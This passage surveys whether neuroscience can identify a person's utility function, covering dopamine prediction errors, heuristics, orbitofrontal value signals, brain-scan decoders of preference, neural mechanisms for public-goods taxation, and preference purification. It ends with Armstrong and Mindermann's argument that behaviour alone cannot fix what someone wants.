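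During learning, that scale looks rather like a utility function. It assigns numbers to outcomes, and the algorithm changes the animal's behaviour to raise their average. But the scale describes what shaped the animal's choices, which may lag behind when rewards change. If the juice from the third action turned bitter, the reward would fall at once, while the policy would change only after more trials. Anyone trying to identify the animal's utility function would then have to choose between the scale that trained it and the choices it now makes.

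### A teaching signal without reward

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a form of learning driven by a signal unrelated to reward. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the usual reward prediction error, but in the tail of the striatum, further back, it rose when the mice moved, and rose more when the movement was less predictable from the sound.

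This second signal is an action prediction error. In the learning rule *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*), replacing the reward, *r*, with 1 if the mouse takes an action and 0 if it doesn't makes *V* the strength of a habit. If a mouse goes left after a certain sound 90% of the time, going left again produces an error of 0.1. Each time the mouse goes left, it strengthens the habit, whether or not it finds a reward.

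Several results fit this account. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. The signal did not respond significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice moved, the mice became more likely to repeat that movement after the same sound. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no such effect.

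The action signal alone cannot teach an animal to find rewards. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that the reward system finds a good action and the action system then makes it a stable habit. This fits Sripada's account of value at work during learning, but it also shows how an animal can keep making a choice after the reason for it has gone. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that a practised animal can bypass its value-based system and rely on what it did in the past. An observer who inferred a utility function from such an animal's choices might be measuring what it used to find rewarding.

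Dopamine also responds to prediction errors that involve neither reward nor movement. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. The dopamine responses that matched monkeys' utility curves for juice therefore reflect only one of dopamine's several functions.

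### Rules of thumb

People can also choose by a heuristic, a shortcut that ignores some of the information. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first, and look at size only if the rents are close. Hayden and Niv point out that people given a table of options often read it one feature at a time across all the options, instead of adding up the merits of each option.

One such rule, the "priority heuristic", reproduces Allais's choices. For gambles with no possible losses, a person following the rule first compares the worst outcomes, and chooses the gamble with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise, they compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and choose the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely if the probabilities differ by at least 10 percentage points. If they don't, the person chooses the gamble with the larger top prize.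 The worst outcome is $1 million under A and nothing under B, so the person chooses A. Under C and D the worst outcome is nothing, with probabilities of 89% and 90%, so they compare the top prizes and choose D. They make the two choices that no utility function can fit, without calculating a value for any gamble.

Sripada concedes that a person using a heuristic doesn't choose between the options directly by their value. He thinks value guides her earlier choice of which heuristic to use. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have proposed that people learn how well each strategy works on each kind of problem, and weigh its accuracy against the time it takes. In their experiments this model did better than simpler accounts of how people choose strategies.

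He makes a similar argument about conflicts between systems in the brain. Suppose a planning system assigns option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a learned policy outputs only a choice, B. The brain can't compare these outputs directly because they are in different forms. But it can estimate how useful it is to follow each system from how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. Wouter Kool and colleagues found that people relied more on planning when more money was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved their results.

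On this account the brain still has a value scale, but the scale ranks ways of deciding rather than outcomes. A woman's brain could register that planning her holidays is worth the effort without storing a value for a holiday at the lake or in the mountains. Learning which method works does require judging how things turned out, so the brain must assign values to outcomes at some point. But those values could be just reactions to the holidays she has had, in which case they would not cover holidays she has never taken.

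### Whether algebra can remove the utilities

A further difficulty is that some heuristics lead to exactly the same choices as utilities do. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) shows how to convert many theories that calculate utilities into theories that don't. Take a choice between a 50% chance of $6 and an 80% chance of $4. The expected winnings are $3.00 and $3.20, so someone who maximises them takes the second gamble. Someone else might notice that each probability is 15 points from their average of 65%, a relative difference of about 23%, while each prize is $1 from their average of $5, a difference of 20%. If she picks the gamble that is better on whichever feature differs more, she also takes the second one.

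The two methods always agree. Let *P* and *R* be the average probability and prize, and let the first gamble be better than average by *p* and *r*, either of which may be negative. The first gamble has higher expected winnings when

(*P* + *p*)(*R* + *r*) > (*P* − *p*)(*R* − *r*),

and multiplying this out gives *p*/*P* + *r*/*R* > 0. The second form compares features and never calculates what either gamble is worth. Piantadosi and Hayden add that, on plausible assumptions, the two kinds of theory also predict similar brain activity.

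In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, a commentary on their paper, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) objected that the method fails for the choices in his own experiments. The method uses relative differences, such as how much larger one probability is than another, but there is no such difference to calculate between apple and orange flavour. He thought the flavours could be compared only by working out how much the animal values each. He also gave the example of lottery tickets that cost money, where the price has to be subtracted from the expected winnings.

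Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, answered that the brain could use a lookup table that assigns a number to each flavour, much as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had assigned one to each juice. They also rearranged the lottery example so that nobody needs to calculate a ticket's net worth. Their algebra is correct, but the rearranged rule includes the average probability multiplied by the average prize, which is itself a kind of expected value. And a lookup table that reflects how much the animal likes each flavour is already a small value scale. Whether the brain ever combines flavour and amount into one number remains in dispute. Choices can't settle that, but chosen value cells appear to signal such a combination.

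For the as-if view the dispute hardly matters, since the same utility function describes both procedures.

### A mechanism that breaks the axioms

Sripada's most important distinction is between axiomatic theories, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which only represent preferences, and mechanistic theories, which describe a process inside the head that produces them. That process may use a value scale and still produce preferences that satisfy no axioms.

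He illustrates this with job candidates. Candidate A has a good personality but a weak work ethic, B is the reverse, and employers choose each about half the time. When a third candidate very similar to A applies, the share choosing B stays at about half, while A and the newcomer get about a quarter each. In one mechanistic theory, multi-attribute decision field theory, an employer's attention moves at random between personality and work ethic. Candidates gain points when they look better on the feature she is considering, and the first to reach a threshold gets the job. Only B gains when she thinks about work ethic, while A and the newcomer both gain when she thinks about personality, so they split the wins.

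Sripada regards such effects as decisive against standard expected utility theory, but this example is less damaging than he suggests. If half of all employers care mainly about work ethic and half about personality, each could have a stable ranking and the shares would be the same. The decoy effect is harder to explain this way. Adding a candidate who is slightly worse than A in every way can make people more likely to choose A. No mixture of stable rankings produces this, because someone who preferred B to A has no reason to switch when a worse version of A is added.

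Decision field theory also explains decoy effects, so they don't refute the common-currency hypothesis. But it explains them by letting an option's value depend on the other options available and on where attention happens to fall, and a function from outcomes to numbers can't depend on either. Sripada accepts this and defends the value scale as a mechanism, without claiming that it satisfies the axioms.

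### Maps, goods and actions

Some neuroscientists doubt that the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) compares the value theory of the region with "task state" theory, which holds that it represents a map of the current situation. For example, someone waiting at a kerb can stay or cross, and crossing might have a 60% chance of getting her to the other pavement and a 40% chance of putting her in hospital. The map contains these states and the chances of moving between them. It also includes facts a person has to infer, such as which rule is in force in a card game.

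Damage to the region provides evidence for this theory. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage have trouble switching away from a food they have eaten their fill of, but they learn which objects go with which foods as well as other monkeys do. This is surprising if the region stores values. But task state theory has problems too, because other regions, such as the hippocampus, also represent task states, and monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones on a task that required tracking an unseen strategy. Barack describes a partial reconciliation in which the region sets or updates the values of states on a map that other regions help maintain.

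Padoa-Schioppa has responded to the evidence on learning by saying that, in principle, values in economic choice and values in learning "have nothing to do with one another". This is hard to reconcile with Sripada's defence. If Padoa-Schioppa is right, evidence that the brain uses a reward scale during learning is not evidence that orbitofrontal neurons represent values when an animal chooses.

Value signals also appear in too many brain areas for any one of them to be the obvious candidate for a utility function. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that reward affects activity even in the visual cortex, where it may just sharpen the response to important sights. Other signals may belong to separate decision systems that control behavior at different times. In both rats and monkeys, value signals appeared earlier in the ventral striatum than in the frontal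 regions. Nobody knew whether the signals had to agree. If two of them rank the same options differently, they can't both be the person's utility function.

Neuroscientists have also disagreed about what the brain assigns values to. Glimcher's early experiments found neurons whose activity depended on the size and probability of the reward for looking in a particular direction, so the values seemed to be attached to eye movements. The values Padoa-Schioppa found were attached to juices. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, reports that most neuroeconomists now favour goods, but he thinks they have tested too narrow a range of choices. Outside the laboratory, people often have to act in order to decide, as when a diner picks up two bottles of wine to read the labels. Petracca prefers Paul Cisek's "distributed consensus" model, in which the brain evaluates goods and actions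 in parallel until the two evaluations lead to the same choice.

Either answer is compatible with decision theory, which assigns utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to the actions that might produce them. But a signal attached to an action combines the value of the outcome with the effort of the movement and the chance of success. Researchers would have to separate these three factors to recover a utility function.

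Petracca also describes the criticisms of the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who calls Glimcher's neural quantity "true" utility but doesn't mean it as praise. Fumagalli argues that neuroeconomists set out to clarify decision utility and experienced utility, but added another notion that made matters less clear. His complaint is fair when applied to the word "true". A firing rate can be real without there being any special reason to equate it with what a person wants, especially when researchers identified it by how well it matched her choices.

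### From juice to whole lives

Even a perfect utility signal for juice would cover only a tiny part of what a utility function is supposed to cover. In decision theory, an outcome includes everything the person cares about. For the father who would die for his child, the outcome is a world in which the child grows up and he is not there. A monkey choosing between juices gets a few drops of one or the other, while everything else in its life stays the same. Petracca observes that most of the recordings concern free choices between two goods offered at the same time. In an August 2026 review of the field, Zheng and colleagues still called for researchers to extend their work from laboratory tasks to real decisions.

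Recording more brain activity would not be enough to close this gap. Just twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a person has children, lives abroad or works outdoors, allow more than a million possible lives (2²⁰). Researchers could measure responses to each feature separately and add them up, but the total would be right only if the worth of each feature did not depend on the others. Living abroad, for example, may be wonderful for someone without children but miserable for someone whose children stayed behind.

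Scales from different sessions would also be hard to join. With range adaptation, the same firing rate could stand for the value of a snack in one session and of a house in another. To put both on one scale, researchers would need choices that link them, perhaps through money. Each link would bring in the inconsistencies that Lichtenstein and Slovic found when people priced bets.

Some brain-scan studies cover more than consumption. The study of hypothetical rescues suggests that the same brain systems can respond to outcomes a person only imagines, although Petracca reports the view that decisions based on moral values do not rely on the orbitofrontal cortex. Either way, the scanner measures a response to a description of the outcome. The father's brain can react to the thought of his child's future, but the reaction will depend on how vividly and accurately he pictures it.

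A complete utility function would assign a number to every possible life and world. Nobody has ever thought of most of these, including many that might exist centuries from now. No present signal in a person's brain corresponds to the outcomes she has never considered. At most, her brain contains whatever would produce a response if she considered them, and that response could depend on what she had learned by then and how the question was put to her.

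## Predicting what people want from brain activity alone

A brain signal could have practical uses even if it fell far short of a utility function. Economists usually infer how much people value something from what they buy, but people don't buy clean air directly, and some choices have not come up yet. Bernheim allows that even the most sceptical economist must admit that the usual data are sometimes missing. Brain scans might fill the gap if they could be used to predict which of two things a person would choose before she had chosen either.

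### Looking without choosing

*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2014) tested whether brain activity alone can predict what people want. People lay in a scanner and looked at snack foods without having to decide anything. The researchers then built models that related this brain activity to people's later choices between foods.

The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes and records the activity in each one while the person looks at an item. A simple model of this kind multiplies the activity in each cube by that cube's weight and adds up the results to get a score for the item. If two items score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted probability that the person will choose the first is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)). That is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first is one point higher. A computer searches for the weights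 that best reproduce choices the researchers already know.

With thousands of weights and perhaps a hundred choices, some set of weights will fit the choices almost perfectly even if the brain activity is pure noise. Researchers therefore have to test the model on choices they did not use to fit it. Smith and colleagues predicted choices involving new items, which a model could not do if it had only memorised the response to each food. They also predicted the choices of new groups of people. They concluded only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach can work.

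Other researchers have found similar results. In 2010 Anita Tusche and colleagues used brain activity to predict which cars people would say they were willing to buy, even when the cars had appeared only in the background of another task. In 2011 Ifat Levy and colleagues used activity recorded while people looked at consumer goods to predict which ones they later chose outside the scanner.

The predictions are often not very accurate. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted which of two food packages people would choose. Even in the brain regions that worked best, the predictions were right at most 61.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guessing is also a weak baseline, since always naming the more popular product might do better than 61% without a scanner.

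But a signal can be useful even if its accuracy is low. Suppose each reading contains random noise, and the reading for a person's preferred item is higher on average by 0.4 standard deviations of that noise. Comparing one reading of each item picks out the preferred one with probability Φ(0.4/√2), or 61%, where Φ converts the size of the difference into a probability, as it did for the monkeys' choices. If she looks at each item nine times and the noise is independent each time, averaging the readings cuts the noise to a third and raises the probability to 80%. However, if the signal measures something slightly different from her preference, averaging does not remove the resulting error.

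### New people and new kinds of goods

The most demanding test of a decoder, a model that predicts preferences from brain activity, is to train it on one kind of good and test it on another. In 2014 Jörg Gross and colleagues scanned people while they imagined how much they would enjoy various snacks and activities, such as playing sport or going out for drinks. A decoder trained on snacks could predict which activities a person preferred, and vice versa. Decoders trained on some participants could also predict the preferences of others. This is good evidence for a common currency, at least between things that people can easily imagine enjoying.

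*Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, a more recent study of opioid addiction, trained decoders to distinguish offers of money that a participant valued highly from those she valued less. Decoders trained on gambles with known odds also worked on gambles with unknown odds, and vice versa, in all three brain regions tested. But the study sorted offers into only two groups, high and low, so the decoders did not measure how far apart two offers were in value, which cardinal utility requires. In one of the regions, decoding was also less reliable in people with an addiction, so a method that works on most people may fail with some of those whose preferences are hardest to judge from their behaviour.

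Brain activity can also predict what strangers will do. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used data from small groups of volunteers to forecast choices in internet markets. The accuracy of forecasts based on the volunteers' behaviour depended on how closely the volunteers resembled the people in the market, but forecasts based on their brain activity were better than chance regardless. Genevsky and colleagues think this is because people's early emotional reactions to an option are more alike than their final decisions. If so, the method works because it picks up what people have in common, which is useful for marketing. Measuring one particular person's utility function would also require knowing what happens between that person's first reaction and decision.

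### Taxing people according to a scan

A signal that is right 60% of the time is a poor guide to any one choice, but a group can use it to get its members to report truthfully how much they value something. Public goods, such as street lamps, benefit everyone nearby whether or not they helped to pay. If residents pay according to how much they say a lamp is worth to them, they have a reason to understate its value.

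Economists have proved that no set of rules based only on what people report can guarantee four conditions at once: the group provides a public good exactly when it is worth the cost, honesty is each member's best policy whatever the others do, the members' payments cover the cost, and everyone can expect to gain by taking part. Krajbich (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, showed that rules that also use brain scans can meet all four conditions, even if the scans are often wrong.

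Suppose a lamp costs $5 per resident. Half of the residents value it at $10 and the others at $2, so it is worth building. Charging $9 to those who report $10 and $1 to those who report $2 would cover the cost and leave everyone better off. But a resident who values the lamp at $10 could save $8 by reporting $2.

Now suppose a scanner can tell which kind of resident someone is 60% of the time. Residents are now charged $14 for reporting $10 and $6 for reporting $2, but they pay $25 less if the scanner's reading matches their report and $25 more if it does not.

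| Report | Scanner indicates $10 | Scanner indicates $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | receives $11 | pays $39 |
| $2 | pays $31 | receives $19 |

If the woman is honest, the scan matches her report 60% of the time, and she pays 0.6 × (−11) + 0.4 × 39 = $9 on average. If she lies, it matches only 40% of the time, and she pays 0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × (−19) = $11 on average. Lying saves her $8 on the basic charge but costs her an average of $10 on what amounts to a bet that the scan will match her report. A resident who values the lamp at $2 pays an average of $1 if he is honest and $19 if he lies. These figures assume that the lamp will go up whatever any one resident reports. The honest payments average $5 per resident, which covers the cost.

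With these stakes, people do better by reporting honestly if the scanner is right more than 58% of the time. The stakes would have to be higher for a less accurate scanner, and at 50% accuracy no stakes would be high enough, because an honest report would match the scan no more often than a lie.

In Krajbich's experiment, ten people each made 50 decisions in a scanner, as members of groups of 5 to 25. At the start of each decision, a screen showed how much an imaginary public good would be worth to them, either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10. They were told that the scanner had been correct about 60% of the time in an earlier test, and they knew how the taxes worked. They reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time. The groups obtained 93% of the greatest possible benefit, while the best rules without a scanner would in theory have yielded 23%.

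Yet these results are weak evidence that a scanner can read what people want. The classifier was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The participants got no feedback and thought the classifier was right 64% of the time. A scanner that did nothing would have kept them just as honest until they found out it didn't work. The experimenters also assigned the values, so the classifier could at most detect whether someone had just seen a large or small number. Krajbich notes that pupil dilation might work equally well, since the rules require only a signal that carries some information about value.

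Risk is also a problem. In the street lamp example, an honest woman has a 40% chance of paying $39 for a lamp worth $10 to her. Krajbich's participants received their average payoff over 50 decisions, which evened out such losses, but a town builds a particular lamp only once.

Antonio Rangel, one of Krajbich's co-authors, was more ambitious. In a Caltech announcement, he imagined replacing a vote on a new highway with brain scans of a random sample of the people who would benefit, to see whether the highway was worth the money. The scanner would have to measure how much people themselves value a public project, which is much harder than detecting a number they have just read.

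*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015), by Khaw, Grab and colleagues, including Glimcher, came closer to testing this. Governments sometimes value the environment by surveying people about what they would pay to protect it, and the study compared such answers with brain activity. For the kinds of goods used in earlier studies, activity in the usual value regions matched people's preferences. For environmental proposals, people's stated values did not correlate with that activity, either individually or on average. In some participants, they correlated instead with activity in a region associated with cognitive control and changes of strategy.

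These people may have had no settled value for the proposals and worked out an answer when asked, as Slovic would expect. Or they may have valued the proposals in a way that the brain regions that respond to snacks do not represent. Researchers cannot tell from the scans which explanation is right, because they identified those regions as value regions by studying goods for which they already had data on people's choices.

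### The calibration problem

Researchers train every decoder on choices, bids or ratings, so at best it predicts what the person would have chosen, bid or said. If one decoder were trained on the choices of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students and another on the prices they set, and both worked perfectly, the choice decoder would rank the safer bet higher and the price decoder would rank the riskier one higher. A better scanner would not resolve this disagreement, because the students' choices conflict with their prices.

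The same would happen with the students who put their hands in cold water. A decoder trained on which trial they chose to repeat would rank the long trial higher, and a decoder trained on their pain from moment to moment would rank the short one higher. Researchers have to decide which of these to measure before they build a decoder, and because of the relativity problem that Hayden and Niv describe, they cannot settle that from brain activity alone.

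A decoder can, however, avoid copying random mistakes. Suppose a woman prefers the lake to work but presses the wrong button one time in ten, at random. Because most of her choices are correct, a model fitted to hundreds of them may identify her preference every time, including when she presses the wrong button. Brain data can help remove random errors, although averaging her choices would often do this more easily. But if she consistently overprices bets with large prizes, the model will learn to overprice them too.

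### The comparison with thermometers

A defender of brain measurement can reply that people have often used an instrument to correct the standard they first checked it against. People first trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Later, they trusted the readings over their own sensations. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. At least one of these sensations must be misleading, and a thermometer can show the water's actual temperature. Researchers might likewise start by checking a decoder against people's choices and later use it to identify which of those choices were mistakes.

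Conflicts between choices and prices look rather like conflicts between hands, and the history of thermometers suggests a way to investigate them. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers had evenly spaced scales. He had no independent measure of temperature to test them against, so he checked whether thermometers of one type agreed when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.

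Neuroscientists could try something similar by training separate decoders on choices, bids and ratings, then comparing their predictions for goods that none of them had been trained on. If the choice and rating decoders agreed across many kinds of goods and the bid decoder always disagreed, that would be a reason to distrust bids. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman already attributed most preference reversals to the prices people gave, without using brain scans, but agreement between several kinds of evidence would strengthen the case.

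The analogy is also weaker because both hands are in the same water, which has one temperature however it feels, whereas nobody has shown that a person's choices, prices and ratings are all responses to one value. Berridge's rats wanted salty water that they had only ever disliked, so a decoder for wanting and a decoder for liking could give different results for it and both be correct. Agreement between decoders would be evidence of a single value, but the results with environmental proposals suggest that decoders may not agree far beyond familiar goods.

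It is also unclear what would justify trusting a scan over a choice. Suppose a woman chooses the mountains although a decoder ranks the lake higher. If she is bored in the mountains, goes to the lake every summer after that and says her first choice was a mistake, the scan probably detected something she had missed. But we would trust the scan because of her later choices and her own judgement. If she kept returning happily to the mountains, we would conclude the decoder was wrong.

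Physicists eventually stopped needing anything like her later judgement. From the mid-nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and others defined temperature through the laws of heat rather than by how things feel or how a particular fluid expands. A comparable theory of value would have to explain what makes one option better for a person than another, regardless of what she chooses, feels or says. Neuroscientists have no such theory, and constructivists about utility deny that there could be one. Without it, a conflict between a scan and a choice may be a good reason for her to reconsider, but not for anyone else to overrule her.

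## Separating what a person wants from the errors they make

A person's choices, the prices she puts on things and her brain signals may conflict because she has a consistent utility function but often fails to act on it. If so, someone who understood her errors could correct for them and infer what she wants from her behaviour. Neuroscientists, economists and computer scientists have each developed a version of this idea, and every version needs a way to tell errors from wants.

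### Instincts, habits and plans

Neuroscientists often distinguish three systems in the brain that assign values to possible actions. The Pavlovian system produces inborn responses, such as approaching food and backing away from danger, whether or not they work. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a cup of food moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. The chicks could have reached the food by running away from it, but they kept chasing it.

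The habitual or "model-free" system stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it, but no information about what the action leads to. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, the stored value of pressing stays high until the rat presses again and suffers the result.

The goal-directed or "model-based" system uses knowledge of the world to work out what each action would lead to and how good that would be. A rat that knows the lever yields cheese, and that the cheese is now bad, can stop pressing at once. But planning is slow because there can be many sequences to consider, such as 1,024 for two options at each of ten steps.

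Practice can shift control of behavior from plans to habits. In 1982 Christopher Adams had rats press a lever for sugar either 100 or 500 times, then taught them to associate sugar with illness. Afterwards, the rats that had pressed 100 times pressed much less, while those that had pressed 500 times kept pressing about as much as before.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a two-step gambling task to tell habits from plans. On each of 201 trials, 17 volunteers chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, which paid out money with probabilities that slowly changed.

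The most informative trials are those on which someone chooses the "pink" symbol, lands on the blue screen and wins. If she acts from habit, she will choose the pink symbol again because she won money after choosing it. If she plans, she will switch to the blue symbol, because it leads to the blue screen 70% of the time and she now values that screen more. For example, if she valued both screens at 0.5 before the win and now values the blue one at 0.6, the pink symbol is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and the blue symbol is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

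The volunteers used both habit and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the usual route, as expected from planning. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which an action's value is *w* times its planned value plus (1 − *w*) times its habitual value. The median *w* was 0.39, so habit had somewhat more influence than planning. This figure can vary with the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, a later analysis of the same task, points out that the original version gave people little incentive to plan.

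The researchers also scanned the volunteers and found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both planned and habitual values. Planned values had more influence on this signal in volunteers who planned more. According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, prevailing theories place planning and habit in different circuits, and many neuroscientists had expected the signal to reflect only habitual values. So even if the brain has separate systems for planning and habit, a researcher cannot isolate one system's values simply by recording from one region.

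### Keeping one system and disowning the others

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested that people violate the axioms of expected utility because these three systems, which have conflicting values, all contribute to their choices. The goal-directed system might still use something like a utility function. He thought that, on reflection, people might accept its values as their own and reject the outputs of the other two, which evolved as substitutes for planning that take less computation.

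This separation is appealing in cases like the poisoned cheese. The rat doesn't want poison, and its habit is just out of date. Peter Dayan, the neuroscientist whose account Muehlhauser relied on, noted that all three systems could share one utility function for outcomes and still lead to different choices. If they do share one, a person who disowned her habits and instincts would lose only speed.

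If they don't, she might lose a great deal. Muehlhauser hoped to make Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI guided by people's reflective wishes easier to carry out. But Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer, and joked that someone would then announce that love and friendship had been in the other two systems all along. A parent who jumps up when a baby cries usually does so without planning to. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn reasons that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't do it. Most readers think Huck's sympathy was wiser than his reasoning.

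Planning also needs values, and these may come from outside the planning system. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, rats that had learned to work for food while hungry went on working for it when full, unless they had previously eaten it on a full stomach. They apparently had to learn how the food tasted when they were full before they could use that value in a plan. A planning system cut off from such reactions might have few goals, even if it were very good at reaching them.

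Muehlhauser granted that nobody knew whether the goal-directed system uses a coherent utility function, or how the three systems combine. He proposed to keep whichever system people would endorse on reflection, so their reflection would determine which values are theirs even if we knew everything about the brain. A person presumably uses her goal-directed system to reflect, so it would not be surprising if she endorsed that system.

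### Purifying preferences

Economists face the same choice when people's behaviour depends on details that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked them at what prices they would sell it. Others chose between receiving a mug and receiving money. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Psychologists can explain the gap, since losing a mug feels worse than gaining one feels good, but their explanation does not show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers too little.

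In 2007 and 2009, Bernheim and Rangel developed a cautious way to deal with such cases. They distinguish the objects a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", which may affect her choice but which an economist treats as irrelevant to her welfare. In a cafeteria, the objects are the dishes, and the ancillary conditions include their positions on the counter. If a customer chooses an apple over soup however the dishes are arranged, the economist concludes that the apple is better for her. If she chooses between the apple and the cake by taking whichever is nearer the front, the economist does not rank them.

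This can leave much of a person's ranking blank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest discarding "suspect" choices, made when something impaired her ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her decisions. If she takes the cake only when someone has mislabelled it, the economist can ignore those choices and rank the apple higher. The remaining choices may still leave many pairs of options unranked, so they may not amount to a utility function.

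Other economists assume that consistent preferences exist and try to calculate them. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to questions about hypothetical gambles. They recommend estimating how the patient distorts probabilities, then calculating what he would choose without the distortion.

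For example, suppose the patient once said that living with a certain disability would be as good as an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If full health has utility 1 and death 0, expected utility theory gives the disability a utility of 0.9. But on a typical estimate, people treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%, so the corrected utility is about 0.71. If the doctor can offer an operation with an 80% chance of success, the stated preference implies that she should leave him with the disability, and the corrected one that she should operate. She should use the corrected utility only if his reluctance to gamble was a distortion of what he wanted rather than part of it.

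Infante and colleagues call all these methods "preference purification". They argue that its supporters tacitly picture a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts those preferences through inattention, poor calculation and weak will. Psychologists have evidence for the distortions, but nobody has explained what mental process would give the inner agent consistent preferences.

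They illustrate this with a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent in the cafeteria. They also imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows how good the fruit would be for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that neither is better all things considered, because his feelings and knowledge don't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and it is hard to see what mistake he would make by taking it. So removing all of Joe's errors need not reveal a preference between cake and fruit.

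If a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and the economist would have no reason to suppose that Joe had it all along. Savage's response to Allais's gambles raises a similar problem. The independence axiom required him to change one of his two choices, but changing either one would have satisfied it.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that psychologists can find the inner agent by dividing the mind into a fast, automatic part and a slow, reflective one. The automatic part is older, and the reflective part probably evolved to help it with difficult problems, so there is no particular reason to expect the reflective part to have a complete set of preferences of its own. This is also a good reason to doubt that Muehlhauser's goal-directed system could be extracted intact.

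They accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer buys from the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, she has made a mistake. An observer can rank these options by price, knowing only that she wants to pay less, but has no such ranking for cake and fruit.

Hausman, who supports purifying preferences for some purposes, argues that a person who reasons well can't judge the cake better overall just because it is at the front. But he doesn't claim that good reasoning always produces a ranking, and Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply, ‘On the Econ within’, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they were produced. An economist can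 then correct incoherent preferences without supposing that a rational agent lives inside the person. This answers the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone doesn't favour fruit or cake, because Joe could become coherent by always preferring either one.

### The same behaviour from different wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone never determines what someone wants if we know nothing about how rational that person is. They were writing about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

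They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, *π*, specifies what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants to take it. Her planner, *p*, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

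Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that does what π specifies, whatever the reward function is. So if any planner is possible, a person who follows π could want anything.

Suppose a man smokes every day but says he wants to quit, and a cigarette gives him 3 units of pleasure now. On one account, he is rational and the later harm to his health matters to him as a loss of only 2 units. Smoking scores 3 − 2 = 1, so he smokes. On another account, the harm matters to him as a loss of 10 units, but he is weak-willed and gives everything after the present moment only a fifth of its proper weight. Smoking scores 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1, so he again smokes.

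We could distinguish these two accounts by offering the smoker, on Sunday evening, a pill that will stop him from smoking on Monday. The rational man would refuse it, because Monday's cigarettes are worth 3 − 2 = 1 to him. The weak-willed man would take it, because on Sunday both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so he values Monday's cigarettes at 0.2 × (3 − 10) = −1.4. If the smoker takes the pill, weak will looks like the better explanation.

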